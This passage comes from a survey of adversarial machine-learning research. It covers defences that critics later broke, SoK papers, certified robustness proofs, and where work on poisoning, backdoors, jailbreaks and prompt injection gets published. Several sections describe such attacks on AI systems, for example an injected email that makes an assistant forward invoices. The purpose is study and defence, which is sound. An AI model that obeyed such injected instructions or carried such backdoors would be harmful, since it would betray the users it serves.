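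The problem has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports stronger adaptive attacks that get past defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. These defences differ greatly from k-Winners-Take-All, but their inventors had also tested them against attacks that were too weak. Nasr was still speaking about adaptive attacks at Stanford in June 2026.

### How quickly critics responded

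Most of the refutations first appeared online, where critics did not have to wait for reviewers.

| Defence | Accepted by | First refutation online | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | IEEE symposium, 2016 | July 2016 | Eight months after the defence went online |
| Seven defences | ICLR, 2018 | February 2018 | Before the conference met |
| Thirteen defences | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2018–2020 | February 2020 | From under two months to over a year after publication |
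| AI-Guardian | IEEE symposium, 2023 | July 2023 | Within the year |
| Sabre | IEEE symposium, 2024 | May 2024 | Within the year |

Conferences sometimes published refutations as well as defences. The main refutation of distillation appeared at the same symposium as the defence, a year later. The re-test of the ICLR defences appeared at ICML, which met three months after ICLR that year, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Logit pairing had a similar history.

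The delay matters less to specialists, who follow preprints, than to everyone else. An engineer who looked through the accepted ICLR 2018 papers that spring for a way to protect an image classifier would have found seven unreliable methods, with no indication in the papers that critics had already broken them.

### Defences that held

Adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues presented at ICLR 2018, held up when Athalye and colleagues re-tested it. The network still classified 47% of small colour pictures correctly when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to about 8 brightness steps. Athalye and colleagues noted that the inventors had checked for all the usual signs of a failed search. However, the method was hard to apply to large collections such as ImageNet, and a network trained against one kind of change gained only limited protection against others.

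Na and colleagues' claim also held, but it was much smaller. They reported 16% accuracy when they attacked their own network with one of Carlini and Wagner's strong attacks, at about half the limit used for Madry's network. ICLR still accepted the paper, so its reviewers did not judge defences only by their reported accuracy.

Defences with proofs are safer from this kind of refutation. The four-pixel classifier has a simple proof. If no pixel changes by more than 0.1, the score can fall by at most 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so every cat with a score above 0.8 keeps its label. The proof doesn't cover the cat with a score of 0.5. For deep networks, the calculation is much harder and usually guarantees less robustness than the network actually has.

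Both the security and machine learning communities have accepted defences with proofs. ICLR 2018 included the two papers that Athalye and colleagues left out. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) cites a defence from the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy with guarantees based on differential privacy. Differential privacy limits one person's influence on a published statistic, and in principle the same mathematics can limit how much a small change to the input affects a classifier's output. A proof does not cover mistakes in the code or attacks beyond the stated limit, such as rotating the picture.

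### Why there is no failure rate

These cases are not enough to compare the three broken defences from security with the 20 from machine learning, or to conclude that nearly every defence fails. Distillation, AI-Guardian and Sabre are in this account because somebody broke them. Tramèr and colleagues did not select for failure, but they looked for a variety of ideas and did not draw papers at random.

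The ICLR 2018 study comes closest to a real rate because it covered every paper of a certain kind. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, but all nine came from one conference in one year. If they were a random sample of all such defences, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%. No comparable study covers a security conference, where defence papers were also scarcer. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues counted, only about 25 were not mainly about attacks.

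Failed attacks also tend to go unpublished. Suppose researchers publish 100 defences, and critics examine 20, break 15 and write papers only about those 15. A reader finds 15 re-tests, in all of which the defence failed. But the number of bad defences could be anything from 15 to 95, because nobody has examined the other 80. The choice of targets also depends on a few people. Carlini wrote or co-wrote at least five of the seven papers that reported the breaks described here.

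Even a reliable failure rate would not show whether reviewers kept weak defences out, because that depends on the papers they rejected. If half of the accepted defences fail but nearly all the rejected ones do, the reviewers are screening out weak defences. ICLR would be the easiest place to check, since it publishes rejected papers and their reviews. A research team could pick accepted and rejected defences at random, spend equal time attacking each, and publish every result, including failed attacks. To make the same comparison at security conferences, the team would need the conferences to share their rejected papers.

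## Systematization-of-knowledge papers on attacks and defences

Athalye and colleagues sorted seven failed defences by how each disrupted the gradient, and also reported new attacks. A paper that only sorts and compares other people's work contains little that conference reviewers would count as a new result. In 2010 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy created a category for such papers, called systematization of knowledge (SoK), and many other security venues have adopted it. Machine learning researchers do similar work in surveys, benchmarks and position papers.

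### Why the symposium created the category

The idea for systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers came out of a November 2008 workshop on the science of security, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, an online catalogue of these papers. In their *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*, the organizers of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy recalled complaints that security researchers forgot earlier work and published too many small results that did not improve general understanding. Some people blamed the top conferences for accepting only novel research.

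The organizers expected to accept two to four systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) papers in 2010, but would rather accept none than take papers of doubtful value. The usual programme committee judged them by separate criteria. SoK papers were due six days after research papers, so the organizers warned that they would reject late research papers disguised as SoK papers. They could not promise that hiring committees would value the new category. By 2024 the symposium was publishing 12 SoK papers a year.

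*Other Conferences with SoK Papers* lists 29 other venues that have adopted the SoK category. AISec was the earliest, in 2012, and USENIX Security adopted it in 2024. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are not on the list.

### What an SoK paper has to add

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has changed its criteria for suitable papers since the first *Call for Papers*. The right-hand column comes from the 2027 call.

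| Suitable in 2010 | Suitable in 2027 |
|---|---|
| A survey with a useful perspective on a major area | An important new viewpoint on an established, major area |
| Compelling evidence for or against a long-held belief | The same |
| An extensive, realistic comparison of competing approaches | A convincing, comprehensive new taxonomy |

The organizers now warn that they may reject a survey without a full review if it lacks such insights. They judge an SoK paper by its treatment of existing work, not by new results. They also don't count references toward the page limit, which helps authors who have to cite a whole field.

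Suppose forty papers propose detectors for adversarial examples. A survey would describe the forty methods and perhaps group them by technique. An SoK paper might test all forty against the same adaptive attacks, or show that most of them depend on one assumption that an attacker can violate. USENIX makes a similar distinction for its 2027 symposium, asking authors to examine existing approaches thoroughly, identify gaps and offer new insights instead of only summarizing.

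USENIX will also stop taking replication papers in 2027. A team that re-tests a dozen defences could submit the work as an SoK paper instead, but only if the results support a broader conclusion. A careful re-test of one defence would have to be submitted as an ordinary research paper.

### A scheme for sorting attacks

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues wrote *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) to give several research communities a common way to describe attacks. They complained that work on the subject was scattered across machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation, with no shared vocabulary. The paper appeared at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy, a sister conference of the main symposium.

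They treated the model as one part of a pipeline. A camera photographs a traffic sign, software turns the photograph into numbers, the model produces probabilities, and the car brakes. An attacker can interfere at any of these points. To place an attack in their scheme, a reader has to settle four things:

| What to settle | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Stage | Training, or use of the trained model |
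| Access during training | Read the data, add examples, change existing examples, or change the learning program |
| Access during use | From submitting inputs through the pipeline to knowing the model's design and weights |
| Goal | Confidentiality, privacy, integrity or availability |

In one attack, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on the frames of a pair of glasses so that a face-recognition system misidentified the wearer. The system was already trained, so this is an attack on a model in use. It is white-box because Sharif's team knew the model's internals. They could change what the camera saw but could not directly edit the numbers that reached the model, so Papernot and colleagues list their access as "through pipeline only". The attack targets integrity because the attacker wants a wrong output. It worked well when any wrong identity would do and less well when the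 attacker wanted a particular one.

The backdoor that opens a face-recognition lock for anyone in yellow glasses would look much like Sharif's attack to a guard at the door, but it belongs to the training stage because the attacker tampered with the training data. A defender might catch the backdoor by inspecting the training photographs, but that inspection would not help against Sharif's glasses.

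### Results that the scheme brought together

Papernot and colleagues also connected practical attacks to older theory. Michael Kearns and a co-author had proved a limit on learning from data that an attacker can change:

b ≤ r / (1 + r)

Here r is the learner's target error rate and b is the share of training examples the attacker can modify. For an error rate of 10%, b can be at most 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%. If the attacker can modify more than one example in eleven, no learning algorithm can guarantee 90% accuracy.

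In an experiment, Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade a common type of classifier. Choosing the labels more cleverly reduced this by about ten percentage points. The experiment is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem is about the worst possible attacker and the experiment used a fairly crude one. Someone who read only the experiment might think a training set with 20% bad labels was safe.

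Papernot and colleagues also concluded that attackers can get around a defence that hides the gradient without correcting the model's underlying mistakes. They can build a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it and use them against the original. One of the paper's examples was defensive distillation, which Papernot and McDaniel had helped invent.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had posted an earlier version online in November 2016 as *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*. It included a new "no free lunch" theorem about how a model that learns from limited data has to trade accuracy against resistance to attack. The published version leaves the theorem out of its abstract and list of contributions, and adds a section on whom the owner of a system can trust. It is unclear why they made the change, though an SoK paper does not need to include a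 new theorem.

### A scheme for sorting proofs

*SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* covers a much narrower subject. Li, Xie and Li (2020) organized methods for proving that no change within a given limit can alter a model's answer. The verifier looks for the smallest possible margin between the right class and a wrong one:

margin = smallest value of [score of the right class − score of the wrong class], over all allowed changes

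If the margin is above zero for every wrong class, the model's prediction cannot change. Li and colleagues first divide verification methods by whether they are complete. If a complete method fails to verify an image, an adversarial example exists, but an incomplete method may fail on an image that is safe.

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to show the difference:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

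h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

Let the "cat" score be h₁ and the "dog" score h₂ + 0.5. The picture (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.0 for "cat" and 0.7 for "dog", so the answer is "cat". The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

The quickest incomplete method works out the range of each unit separately. The "cat" score can fall to 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the "dog" score can rise to 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9. The margin appears to be −0.1, so the method cannot verify the picture. But the attacker would have to darken the first pixel to lower "cat" to 0.8 and brighten it to raise "dog" to 0.9, and cannot do both at once. For all allowed changes, the difference between the scores is 2x₂ − 0.5. Since x₂ cannot go below 0.3, the true margin is 0.1 and the picture is safe.

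The quick method would succeed if the attacker's limit were smaller. It can verify this picture for changes of less than 0.075, while the true limit is 0.15.

A complete method can find the exact answer by checking every on/off combination of the hidden units. Two units have four combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Real programs can rule out many of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists do not expect anyone to find a method that is always fast. Li and colleagues point out that approximation is limited too, because unless a famous conjecture in computer science is wrong, no fast method can be guaranteed to verify even a fixed fraction of the true limit for every network.

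### How far the proofs reach

The table shows how this limits what researchers can verify. Li and colleagues rank the approximate methods by tightness, or how close they come to the true margin, from 1 (loosest) to 7 (tightest).

| Method | Tightness | Largest standard collection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate range for each unit | 2 | Tiny ImageNet |
| Linear bounds on each unit ("polyhedra") | 4 | Tiny ImageNet |
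| Linear programming | 5 | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) |
| Semidefinite programming | 6 | CIFAR-10 |
| Bounds on several units together | 7 | CIFAR-10 |
| Complete methods | Exact | CIFAR-10 |

Only one family of methods reaches full-sized ImageNet photographs, and it does so by changing the classifier. A smoothed network classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and gives the most common answer. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the guaranteed limit on the overall size of a change is:

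limit = noise level × z(p)

Here p is the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy correctly, and a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point z(p) standard deviations above its mean. If the noise level is 0.5 and p is 90%, the limit is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker could spread a change of this size evenly over a colour picture 224 pixels square, altering each value by less than half a brightness step, or put it all into one value, altering it by about 163 steps. The same guarantee can therefore look weak or strong depending on the attack the defender has in mind.

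These guarantees are also probabilistic, because the verifier has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. The user accepts a small chance, such as 0.1%, that the verifier certifies an unsafe picture. Li and colleagues found no method that was both complete and probabilistic. Gaps like this are among the more useful results of a taxonomy because they suggest unanswered questions.

Li and colleagues also benchmarked more than 20 methods for verifying networks or training them to be easier to verify, and published the software and full results online. They note that small models trained with strong defences that offer no guarantee can still be highly robust, which complete verification methods can show but most incomplete ones cannot. A low verified accuracy may therefore be due to a loose verification method rather than a weak model.

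Li and colleagues suggest using attacks to find an upper bound on a network's robustness and proofs to find a lower bound. Suppose a network classifies 100 pictures correctly, an attack fails on 60 of them and a verifier certifies 40. Then between 40 and 60 of the pictures are safe. With logit pairing, researchers had only the upper bound, and it kept falling as they ran longer attacks.

### Comparing attacks that use queries

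Evans returned to the question of how to measure attacks in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, written with five co-authors. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) posted it online in October and presented it at SaTML the following spring. The paper cites earlier work on parts of the subject, including a 2019 survey of black-box attacks on computer vision, a 2021 experiment comparing recent attacks, and a 2022 guide to testing attacks developed on substitute models.

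Query counts can mislead when two attacks receive different information from the model. Suppose attack A needs 1,000 queries per picture and receives the model's exact scores, while attack B needs 5,000 and receives only a label such as "cat" or "dog". The difference in queries is then little evidence of which method is better, because each of A's queries returns more information.

Differences in preparation can also distort the result. An attacker who has trained a substitute model on similar pictures can start from an adversarial example that almost works and finish with a few queries. Counting only those queries leaves out the work of collecting data and training the substitute. The choice of pictures also matters, as Evans had found with ZOO. A fair comparison must give both attackers the same feedback, prior data and pictures.

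### Few papers yet on language models

SaTML has published 17 SoK papers in its first four years, according to *SoK Papers in IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Sorted by title, they divide as follows:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Privacy, including attacks on it | 7 |
| Fairness, auditing and explanations | 6 |
| Other attacks | 3 |
| AI systems built on blockchains | 1 |

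None of the ten papers from 2025 and 2026 has jailbreaks, prompt injection or agents in its title, although these subjects dominated the Stanford meeting in June 2026. Two are clearly about language models. In one, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues systematized membership inference and complained in the title that the attacks are "rushing nowhere". In the other, Andreea-Elena Bodea and colleagues covered privacy in systems that look up documents before answering. Quentin Le Roux and colleagues studied an older subject, whether backdoors survive in complete face-recognition systems.

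One likely reason is that organizers of SoK tracks tend to want established research areas. A classification of all known prompt injections written in 2023 would have drawn on few papers and soon been out of date. But SaTML is one small conference, so its list is weak evidence about the whole field.

Papernot and colleagues' scheme still fits prompt injection fairly well. In the example of the email that makes an assistant forward ten invoices, the attacker acts after training, has black-box access and reaches the model only through the pipeline. The sender fits their description of people who can influence a system's inputs from outside. The attacker's goal is harder to place, because their table of attacks on trained models has columns for wrong answers and for stealing training data or the model itself, but none for stealing a user's documents. Extending the scheme to agents would mostly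 require expanding the list of goals.

### Surveys, benchmarks and position papers

Machine learning researchers have no single equivalent of the SoK paper. They often publish surveys in journals, which allow more space. A survey can be the best place for a newcomer to start, but its author may report each defence's claimed accuracy without checking it, and many of the claims made for defences against adversarial examples were false.

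A benchmark is closer to the comparison of competing approaches that the symposium asked for in 2010. The maintainers of RobustBench, for example, can add a new defence without writing a new paper. But a standard test can overrate a defence that takes an unusual attack to break, and a ranking does not explain why the lower-ranked defences failed. Li and colleagues published a taxonomy and a benchmark together.

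ICML and NeurIPS have also run tracks for position papers, in which authors argue for a view. These have something in common with SoK papers that challenge a long-held belief, but they are held to a lower standard of proof. Rando and colleagues' paper on the lack of progress with language models works as a position paper because its argument is interesting even though nobody can measure progress well. An SoK paper with the same title would need compelling evidence that there had been no progress.

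### The 2025 rule on preprints

In 2025 arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post preprints, made it harder to post reviews and position papers in computer science. Researchers submitting one must now include proof that a journal or conference has accepted it after peer review. According to the news site 404 Media, arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, partly because language models had made them easy to write. Its staff described many as "little more than annotated bibliographies". They said the change was mainly stricter enforcement of existing rules, which allowed reviews only at the moderators' discretion.

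Their complaint is similar to the symposium's objection to surveys without insights. But good papers have to wait as well. The three SoK papers described above all went online well before they appeared at a conference:

| Paper | First online | Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | November 2016 | IEEE European Symposium, 2018 |
| Li and colleagues | September 2020 | IEEE symposium, 2023 |
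| Suya and colleagues | October 2023 | SaTML, 2024 |

If arXiv moderators had treated these papers as review articles under the new rule, the papers could not have appeared there until a conference accepted them. It is unclear whether the moderators would have done so. Li and colleagues could have pointed to their benchmark as new research, while Papernot and colleagues would have had a weaker case for the published version of their paper.

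The rule also treats new attacks differently from assessments of existing ones. Researchers can still post a new jailbreak on arXiv right away, but a paper that compares fifty jailbreaks and concludes that most are variants of one idea may need a conference's approval first. It could go on a personal website, but fewer people would find it there. Adding an experiment would help get the paper onto arXiv, although the comparison might be more valuable than the experiment.

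### Whether more taxonomies help

One objection to SoK papers is that each team invents its own categories. The symposium's current rules encourage this by making a new taxonomy one of the three ways to qualify. Four SoK papers in the catalogue from 2023 and 2024 cover explaining or interpreting models. Their titles suggest different angles, but a newcomer would still have to reconcile four sets of categories.

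SoK papers do not agree on basic vocabulary. Li and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the model, while Papernot and colleagues use it for an attacker with some information about the model or its training data, although their table also includes black-box attackers with access to the training data. Papernot and colleagues' 2018 paper was meant to help unify the field's language. Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues still found incompatible uses of the term and wanted to abandon it.

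Even Papernot did not always use the scheme. In his 2018 AISec keynote, published as *A Marauder's Map*, he set aside the usual division into training and test attacks and into confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is weak evidence against the scheme, since he was not trying to review the whole field and referred readers who wanted the classic view to existing surveys. Different questions can need different categories. An engineer deciding where to put a check needs to know which stage of the pipeline is attacked, while a mathematician trying to prove robustness needs to know exactly how large each change can be.

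The other objection is that SoK papers age quickly, which is truer of some parts than others. Papernot and colleagues wrote in 2018 that adversarial training was weak against attackers who adapted to it. They had based this on earlier versions, and Madry's version held up when Athalye and colleagues re-tested it that same year, so the judgement was already going out of date when it was published. Kearns's limit on poisoned data has not aged, because it is a theorem. The warning about hidden gradients has also held up well.

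Few defenders seem to have acted on that warning, however. The inventors of k-Winners-Take-All later hid the gradient on purpose.

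## Who published where

Research on fooling spam and malware detectors appeared mostly at security and data mining meetings. Work on adversarial images began in machine learning and had reached the main security conferences by 2016. Both communities studied poisoning from early on, and both soon took up jailbreaks and prompt injection.

A paper's venue is poor evidence of why its authors submitted it there, or of whether anyone in the other field read it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a defence was presented at SaTML because its authors wanted a mixed audience, because the deadline suited them, or because USENIX Security had rejected it.

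The tables below contain papers whose venues appear in programmes, proceedings or reference lists. They are selections, and they leave out much well-known work.

### Spam and malware detectors

| Authors | Paper or subject | Year | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek | *Adversarial Learning* | 2005 | KDD |
| Barreno and colleagues | *Open Problems in the Security of Learning* | 2008 | AISec |
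| Joseph, Nelson, Tygar and others | Classes of attack, applied to SpamBayes | 2010 | *Machine Learning* (journal) |
| Huang and colleagues | *Adversarial Machine Learning* | 2011 | AISec |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* | 2023 | SaTML |
| Liu and colleagues | Evading detectors of malicious traffic | 2026 | NDSS |
| Frankart and colleagues | Evading fraud detectors on Ethereum | 2026 | SaTML |

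The earliest paper in the table, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) cites, appeared at KDD, a data mining conference outside both groups of main conferences. KDD was an early meeting place for this work. According to *SoK: Applying Machine Learning in Security*, it held an intrusion detection contest in 1999, hosted workshops on privacy and security in 2007 and 2008, and gave the subject a session in its main programme in 2014. ICML also held a workshop on learning, security and privacy in 2014, three years before the run of workshops that began in Long Beach.

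This line of work only partly reached machine learning venues. The Berkeley group published in a machine learning journal, but in a special issue that Laskov had set up for such work. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the main security conferences did not publish many papers on the subject either.

Much of the rest is scattered. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that use tables of data, such as loan applications or network traffic records. The 53 publications it covers came from 46 venues, so even someone who read everything at the seven main conferences would have missed at least 39 of these publications.

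### Adversarial images

| Authors | Subject | Year | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues | Defensive distillation | 2016 | IEEE symposium |
| Metzen and colleagues | A detector for adversarial examples | 2017 | ICLR |
| Carlini and Wagner | Attacks that broke distillation | 2017 | IEEE symposium |
| Carlini and Wagner | Attacks on ten detectors | 2017 | AISec |
| Chen and colleagues | ZOO, an attack by query | 2017 | AISec |
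| Madry and colleagues | Adversarial training | 2018 | ICLR |
| Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | Obfuscated gradients | 2018 | ICML |

Szegedy and colleagues started the machine learning research on adversarial attacks in 2013. Biggio's group in Cagliari published its attacks on neural networks the same year, after several years of work on the security of learning systems. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli traced connections between the older research on simpler models and the newer research on deep networks. They thought people wrongly saw the two as separate and often misunderstood how to test security.

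After that, the division between security and machine learning venues almost disappeared. Both kinds of conference published defences and refutations of them, sometimes by the same people. Carlini and Wagner, for example, criticized one set of machine learning defences at a security workshop and the next set at ICML.

### Poisoning and backdoors

| Authors | Subject | Year | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
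| Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues | Calculating the most harmful training example | 2017 | AISec |
| Liu, Li, Vorobeychik and Oprea | Regression that withstands poisoning | 2017 | AISec |
| Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg | BadNets | 2017 | NIPS workshop |
| Koh, Steinhardt and Liang | Poisoning that gets past filters | 2019 | ICML workshop |
| Clifford and colleagues | A backdoor in a compiler | 2024 | SaTML |
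| Shao and colleagues | Poisoning that makes prompt injection easier | 2025 | AISec |
| Tajalli and colleagues | Backdoors in models for tabular data | 2026 | NDSS |

Research on poisoning began in both security and machine learning. Kearns's limit on learning from altered data is a result in learning theory, while the Berkeley group came to the problem through spam. The BadNets team presented a security scenario, a dishonest contractor, at a machine learning conference, the reverse of what Carlini and Wagner had done with the detectors. The two fields never had to discover each other's work on poisoning the way they did with images. The table may give workshops too large a role, because it includes few papers from the main conferences.

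### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Security researchers had a head start on prompt injection because it resembles attacks on databases. By 2026, both machine learning and security conferences were featuring work on it. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), from the University of Illinois, accompanies a paper that ICML chose as a "spotlight". It discusses a gap in the usual tests, which measure whether the model obeyed the hidden instruction and whether its answer was still useful. At NDSS, Yinan Zhong and colleagues at Zhejiang University presented a defence against prompt injection.

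Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* at SaTML. They trained a separate model to delete malicious instructions from a text before the assistant receives it. The filter compares the text with the user's request, and it works with commercial models whose weights are private. In their tests, attacks almost never succeeded.

| Authors | Subject | Year | Venue |
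|---|---|---|---|
| Greshake and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | 2023 | AISec |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Finding injections by optimization | 2024 | AISec |
| Chen, Wagner and colleagues | Defensive tokens | 2025 | AISec |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | DataFilter | 2026 | SaTML |
| Zhong and colleagues | A defence against indirect injection | 2026 | NDSS |
| Pan and colleagues | Causes of successful jailbreaks | 2026 | NDSS |
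| Rando and colleagues | Lack of progress with language models | 2026 | ICML |
| University of Illinois | Costs of defences against injection | 2026 | ICML |

### Research groups

Few groups have published at only one kind of venue. The first AISec papers on attacks came from Berkeley, where Wagner's group has since published at the IEEE symposium, ICML, AISec and SaTML. Wagner also gave a keynote at the Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop in 2025. Sizhe Chen and Yizhu Wang, who work with him, presented one defence against prompt injection at AISec in October 2025 and another, DataFilter, at SaTML in March 2026.

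Researchers from Cagliari have been closely tied to AISec since Biggio gave its keynote in 2014. Four of the 142 committee members listed for AISec 2026 work in Cagliari.

Papernot and McDaniel started by publishing a defence at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and later set up their own conference. Papernot returned to the symposium in 2026 as programme chair alongside Cristina Nita-Rotaru, with Alina Oprea as general chair. Oprea had been programme co-chair in 2020 and 2021, according to AISec. She and Nita-Rotaru also had a paper at NDSS in 2026 on protecting apps built around language models. People who study attacks on AI now help run the oldest security conference, though programme chairs do not decide alone which papers it accepts.

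ETH Zurich has at least two groups in the field, Tramèr's and Vechev's. Tramèr's group had two full papers and an abstract at the 2025 Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop, and it wrote the AISec 2026 paper on *Trojan Hippo Bench* with Wagner's group. Vechev spoke about proofs of robustness in 2021 and helped write a SaTML 2026 systematization paper on collecting less personal data.

CISPA is a security centre with a growing presence in machine learning. It had 10 papers at ICML in 2025, according to CISPA (2025), and 16 a year later. CISPA (2026) lists another 20 at ICLR. Most have nothing to do with attackers, but at least three deal with membership inference. In one, Dariush Wahdany and colleagues found that a model trained only on public data can leak private data if someone used the private data to choose the public examples.

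Lorenzo Rossi of CISPA shared a best paper award for work on membership inference at the IEEE workshop in 2025, then had two papers on the same subject at ICLR in 2026. One addresses the difficulty of finding texts that were certainly not in a model's training data. Training data often contain random strings, such as the addresses of cryptocurrency wallets. A tester can generate new strings of the same kind and check whether the model treats the old ones differently. The new strings contain no references to later events that would distinguish them from the old ones.

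### Authors and reviewers in common

The count below uses three programmes to show roughly how many people move between venues. It covers everyone with a paper or extended abstract at the Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop (DLSP) in May 2025, at AISec in October 2025, or on the first day of SaTML in March 2026. The DLSP listing is from IEEE and the SaTML listing is from IEEE SaTML. The count includes each person once per programme, matched by name, and excludes keynote speakers.

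| Programmes | Authors in each | Authors in both |
|---|---|---|
| DLSP 2025 and AISec 2025 | 57 and 104 | 3 (Konstantin Böttinger, Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Kowatsch) |
| AISec 2025 and SaTML 2026 | 104 and 89 | 4 (Basel Alomair, Sizhe Chen, David Wagner, Yizhu Wang) |
| DLSP 2025 and SaTML 2026 | 57 and 89 | 1 (Chhavi Yadav) |

Eight of the 242 authors (3%) appear in more than one programme, and nobody appears in all three. All four people in the middle row worked together on DataFilter, so the row represents one group. The overlap is low partly because the meetings are small. Tramèr had no paper at AISec in 2025 but had one in 2026, and a count over five years would include many more such cases.

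Reviewers and organizers overlap more. Six of the 57 DLSP authors (11%) are on AISec's 2026 committee, including Lorenzo Cavallaro, who also gave a SaTML keynote that year. Three of the six people who chaired sessions on SaTML's first day, Thorsten Eisenhofer, Klim Kireev and Laskov, had reviewed for AISec in 2025. Eisenhofer was also on SaTML's programme committee, according to BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin research institute, and Laskov also reviewed for DLSP. But none of the 27 people on DLSP's 2025 committee is on AISec's 2026 committee.

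Some of the same people may therefore review a submission at different venues, even though most authors in one programme do not appear in the next. This could help standards spread, but it could also leave an author with fewer places to publish an idea that a few people dislike.

Counting by employer would give different results. CISPA has eight people on AISec's 2026 committee and ETH Zurich has five. Berkeley has none, although its researchers helped write one of that year's two runner-up papers.

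### How much of each programme is about attacks on AI

The NDSS Symposium lists its 265 papers for 2026 in alphabetical order. Among the first 59, from "A Causal Perspective" to "Constructive Noise", 13 titles (22%) concern attacks on AI systems or defences against them:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Apps and server software built around language models | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | 2 |
| Backdoors | 2 |
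| Membership inference | 2 |
| Evasion and adversarial examples | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 1 |
| Removing watermarks from AI-generated text | 1 |

By a stricter count, 10 of the 59 titles (17%) contain "jailbreak", "prompt injection", "backdoor", "membership inference", "evasion" or "adversarial example". Both counts leave out papers that use AI as a tool, such as one on finding bugs in industrial controllers with a language model. If the 59 titles were a random sample, the share under the broader count would probably be between about 14% and 33% for the whole programme.

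That is still well above the 88 of 1,549 papers, or 6%, that Apruzzese and colleagues found at all four security conferences between 2019 and 2021. At that rate, only three or four of the 59 would have been about attacks on AI. Some of the difference may come from the choice of conference or from how each count treated privacy and language model software. The number of papers has grown faster than the share because the conferences have expanded. According to *Unveiling the Sentinels* (2023), NDSS published 83 papers in 2022, less than a third of its total for 2026.

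No comparable count seems to exist for NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. A crude upper estimate can be made from a list of preprints kept by Waseda University (2026), which continues one that Carlini used to maintain. A program trained on the 13,697 papers in Carlini's list selects new preprints with an estimated probability of at least 40% of belonging on it. It selected 2,806 in the year to 1 September 2026. The three conferences accepted about 17,200 papers in their latest rounds. If all 2,806 preprints had been among them, the share would have been 16%, but many must have gone elsewhere.

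Attacks are a minor subject at the machine learning conferences, but if only 2% of the papers there were about attacks, that would be about 340 papers, more than NDSS published on all subjects. Someone who wants to follow the field therefore cannot skip these conferences.

### Citations between the communities

No study seems to have counted how often papers from one community cite papers from the other, though some reviews contain partial evidence. *Landseer* (2026) selects 54 works on defences for machine learning, of which 28 appeared at the three main machine learning conferences and seven at the four main security conferences. This four-to-one lead means less because the machine learning conferences are much larger. One team also chose the 54 works, and they do not cover the whole field.

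Most research on the security and privacy of medical AI appears outside both the security and the AI conferences. *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* includes 12 papers from five security conferences, 16 from four AI conferences, and 73 from wider searches of Google Scholar and arXiv.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the attack and defence papers that systematization papers cite. Eight of the ten systematization papers in its table cite more attacks than defences. The main exception is the one by Li and colleagues on proofs of robustness, which cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. The table does not separate the cited papers by community. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examines 30 papers that use machine learning as a tool, all from the four security conferences, and finds at least three methodological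 problems in each. It has no matching sample from the machine learning community.

A proper citation study would have to account for the different sizes of the two fields. Suppose researchers have published 1,000 papers on attacks, 800 in machine learning and 200 in security. If authors ignored venue, about 20% of their citations would go to security papers. If machine learning authors gave security papers 10% of their citations, they would be citing security half as often as expected. But if security had produced only 100 of the 1,000 papers, 10% would be the expected share.

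Even that would not measure influence very well, since authors sometimes cite a paper only to acknowledge that it exists. Individual cases can be clearer. The University of Illinois researchers cite Greshake and colleagues' AISec paper to explain why prompt injection is possible, so an idea from a security workshop became part of the starting point for an ICML paper.
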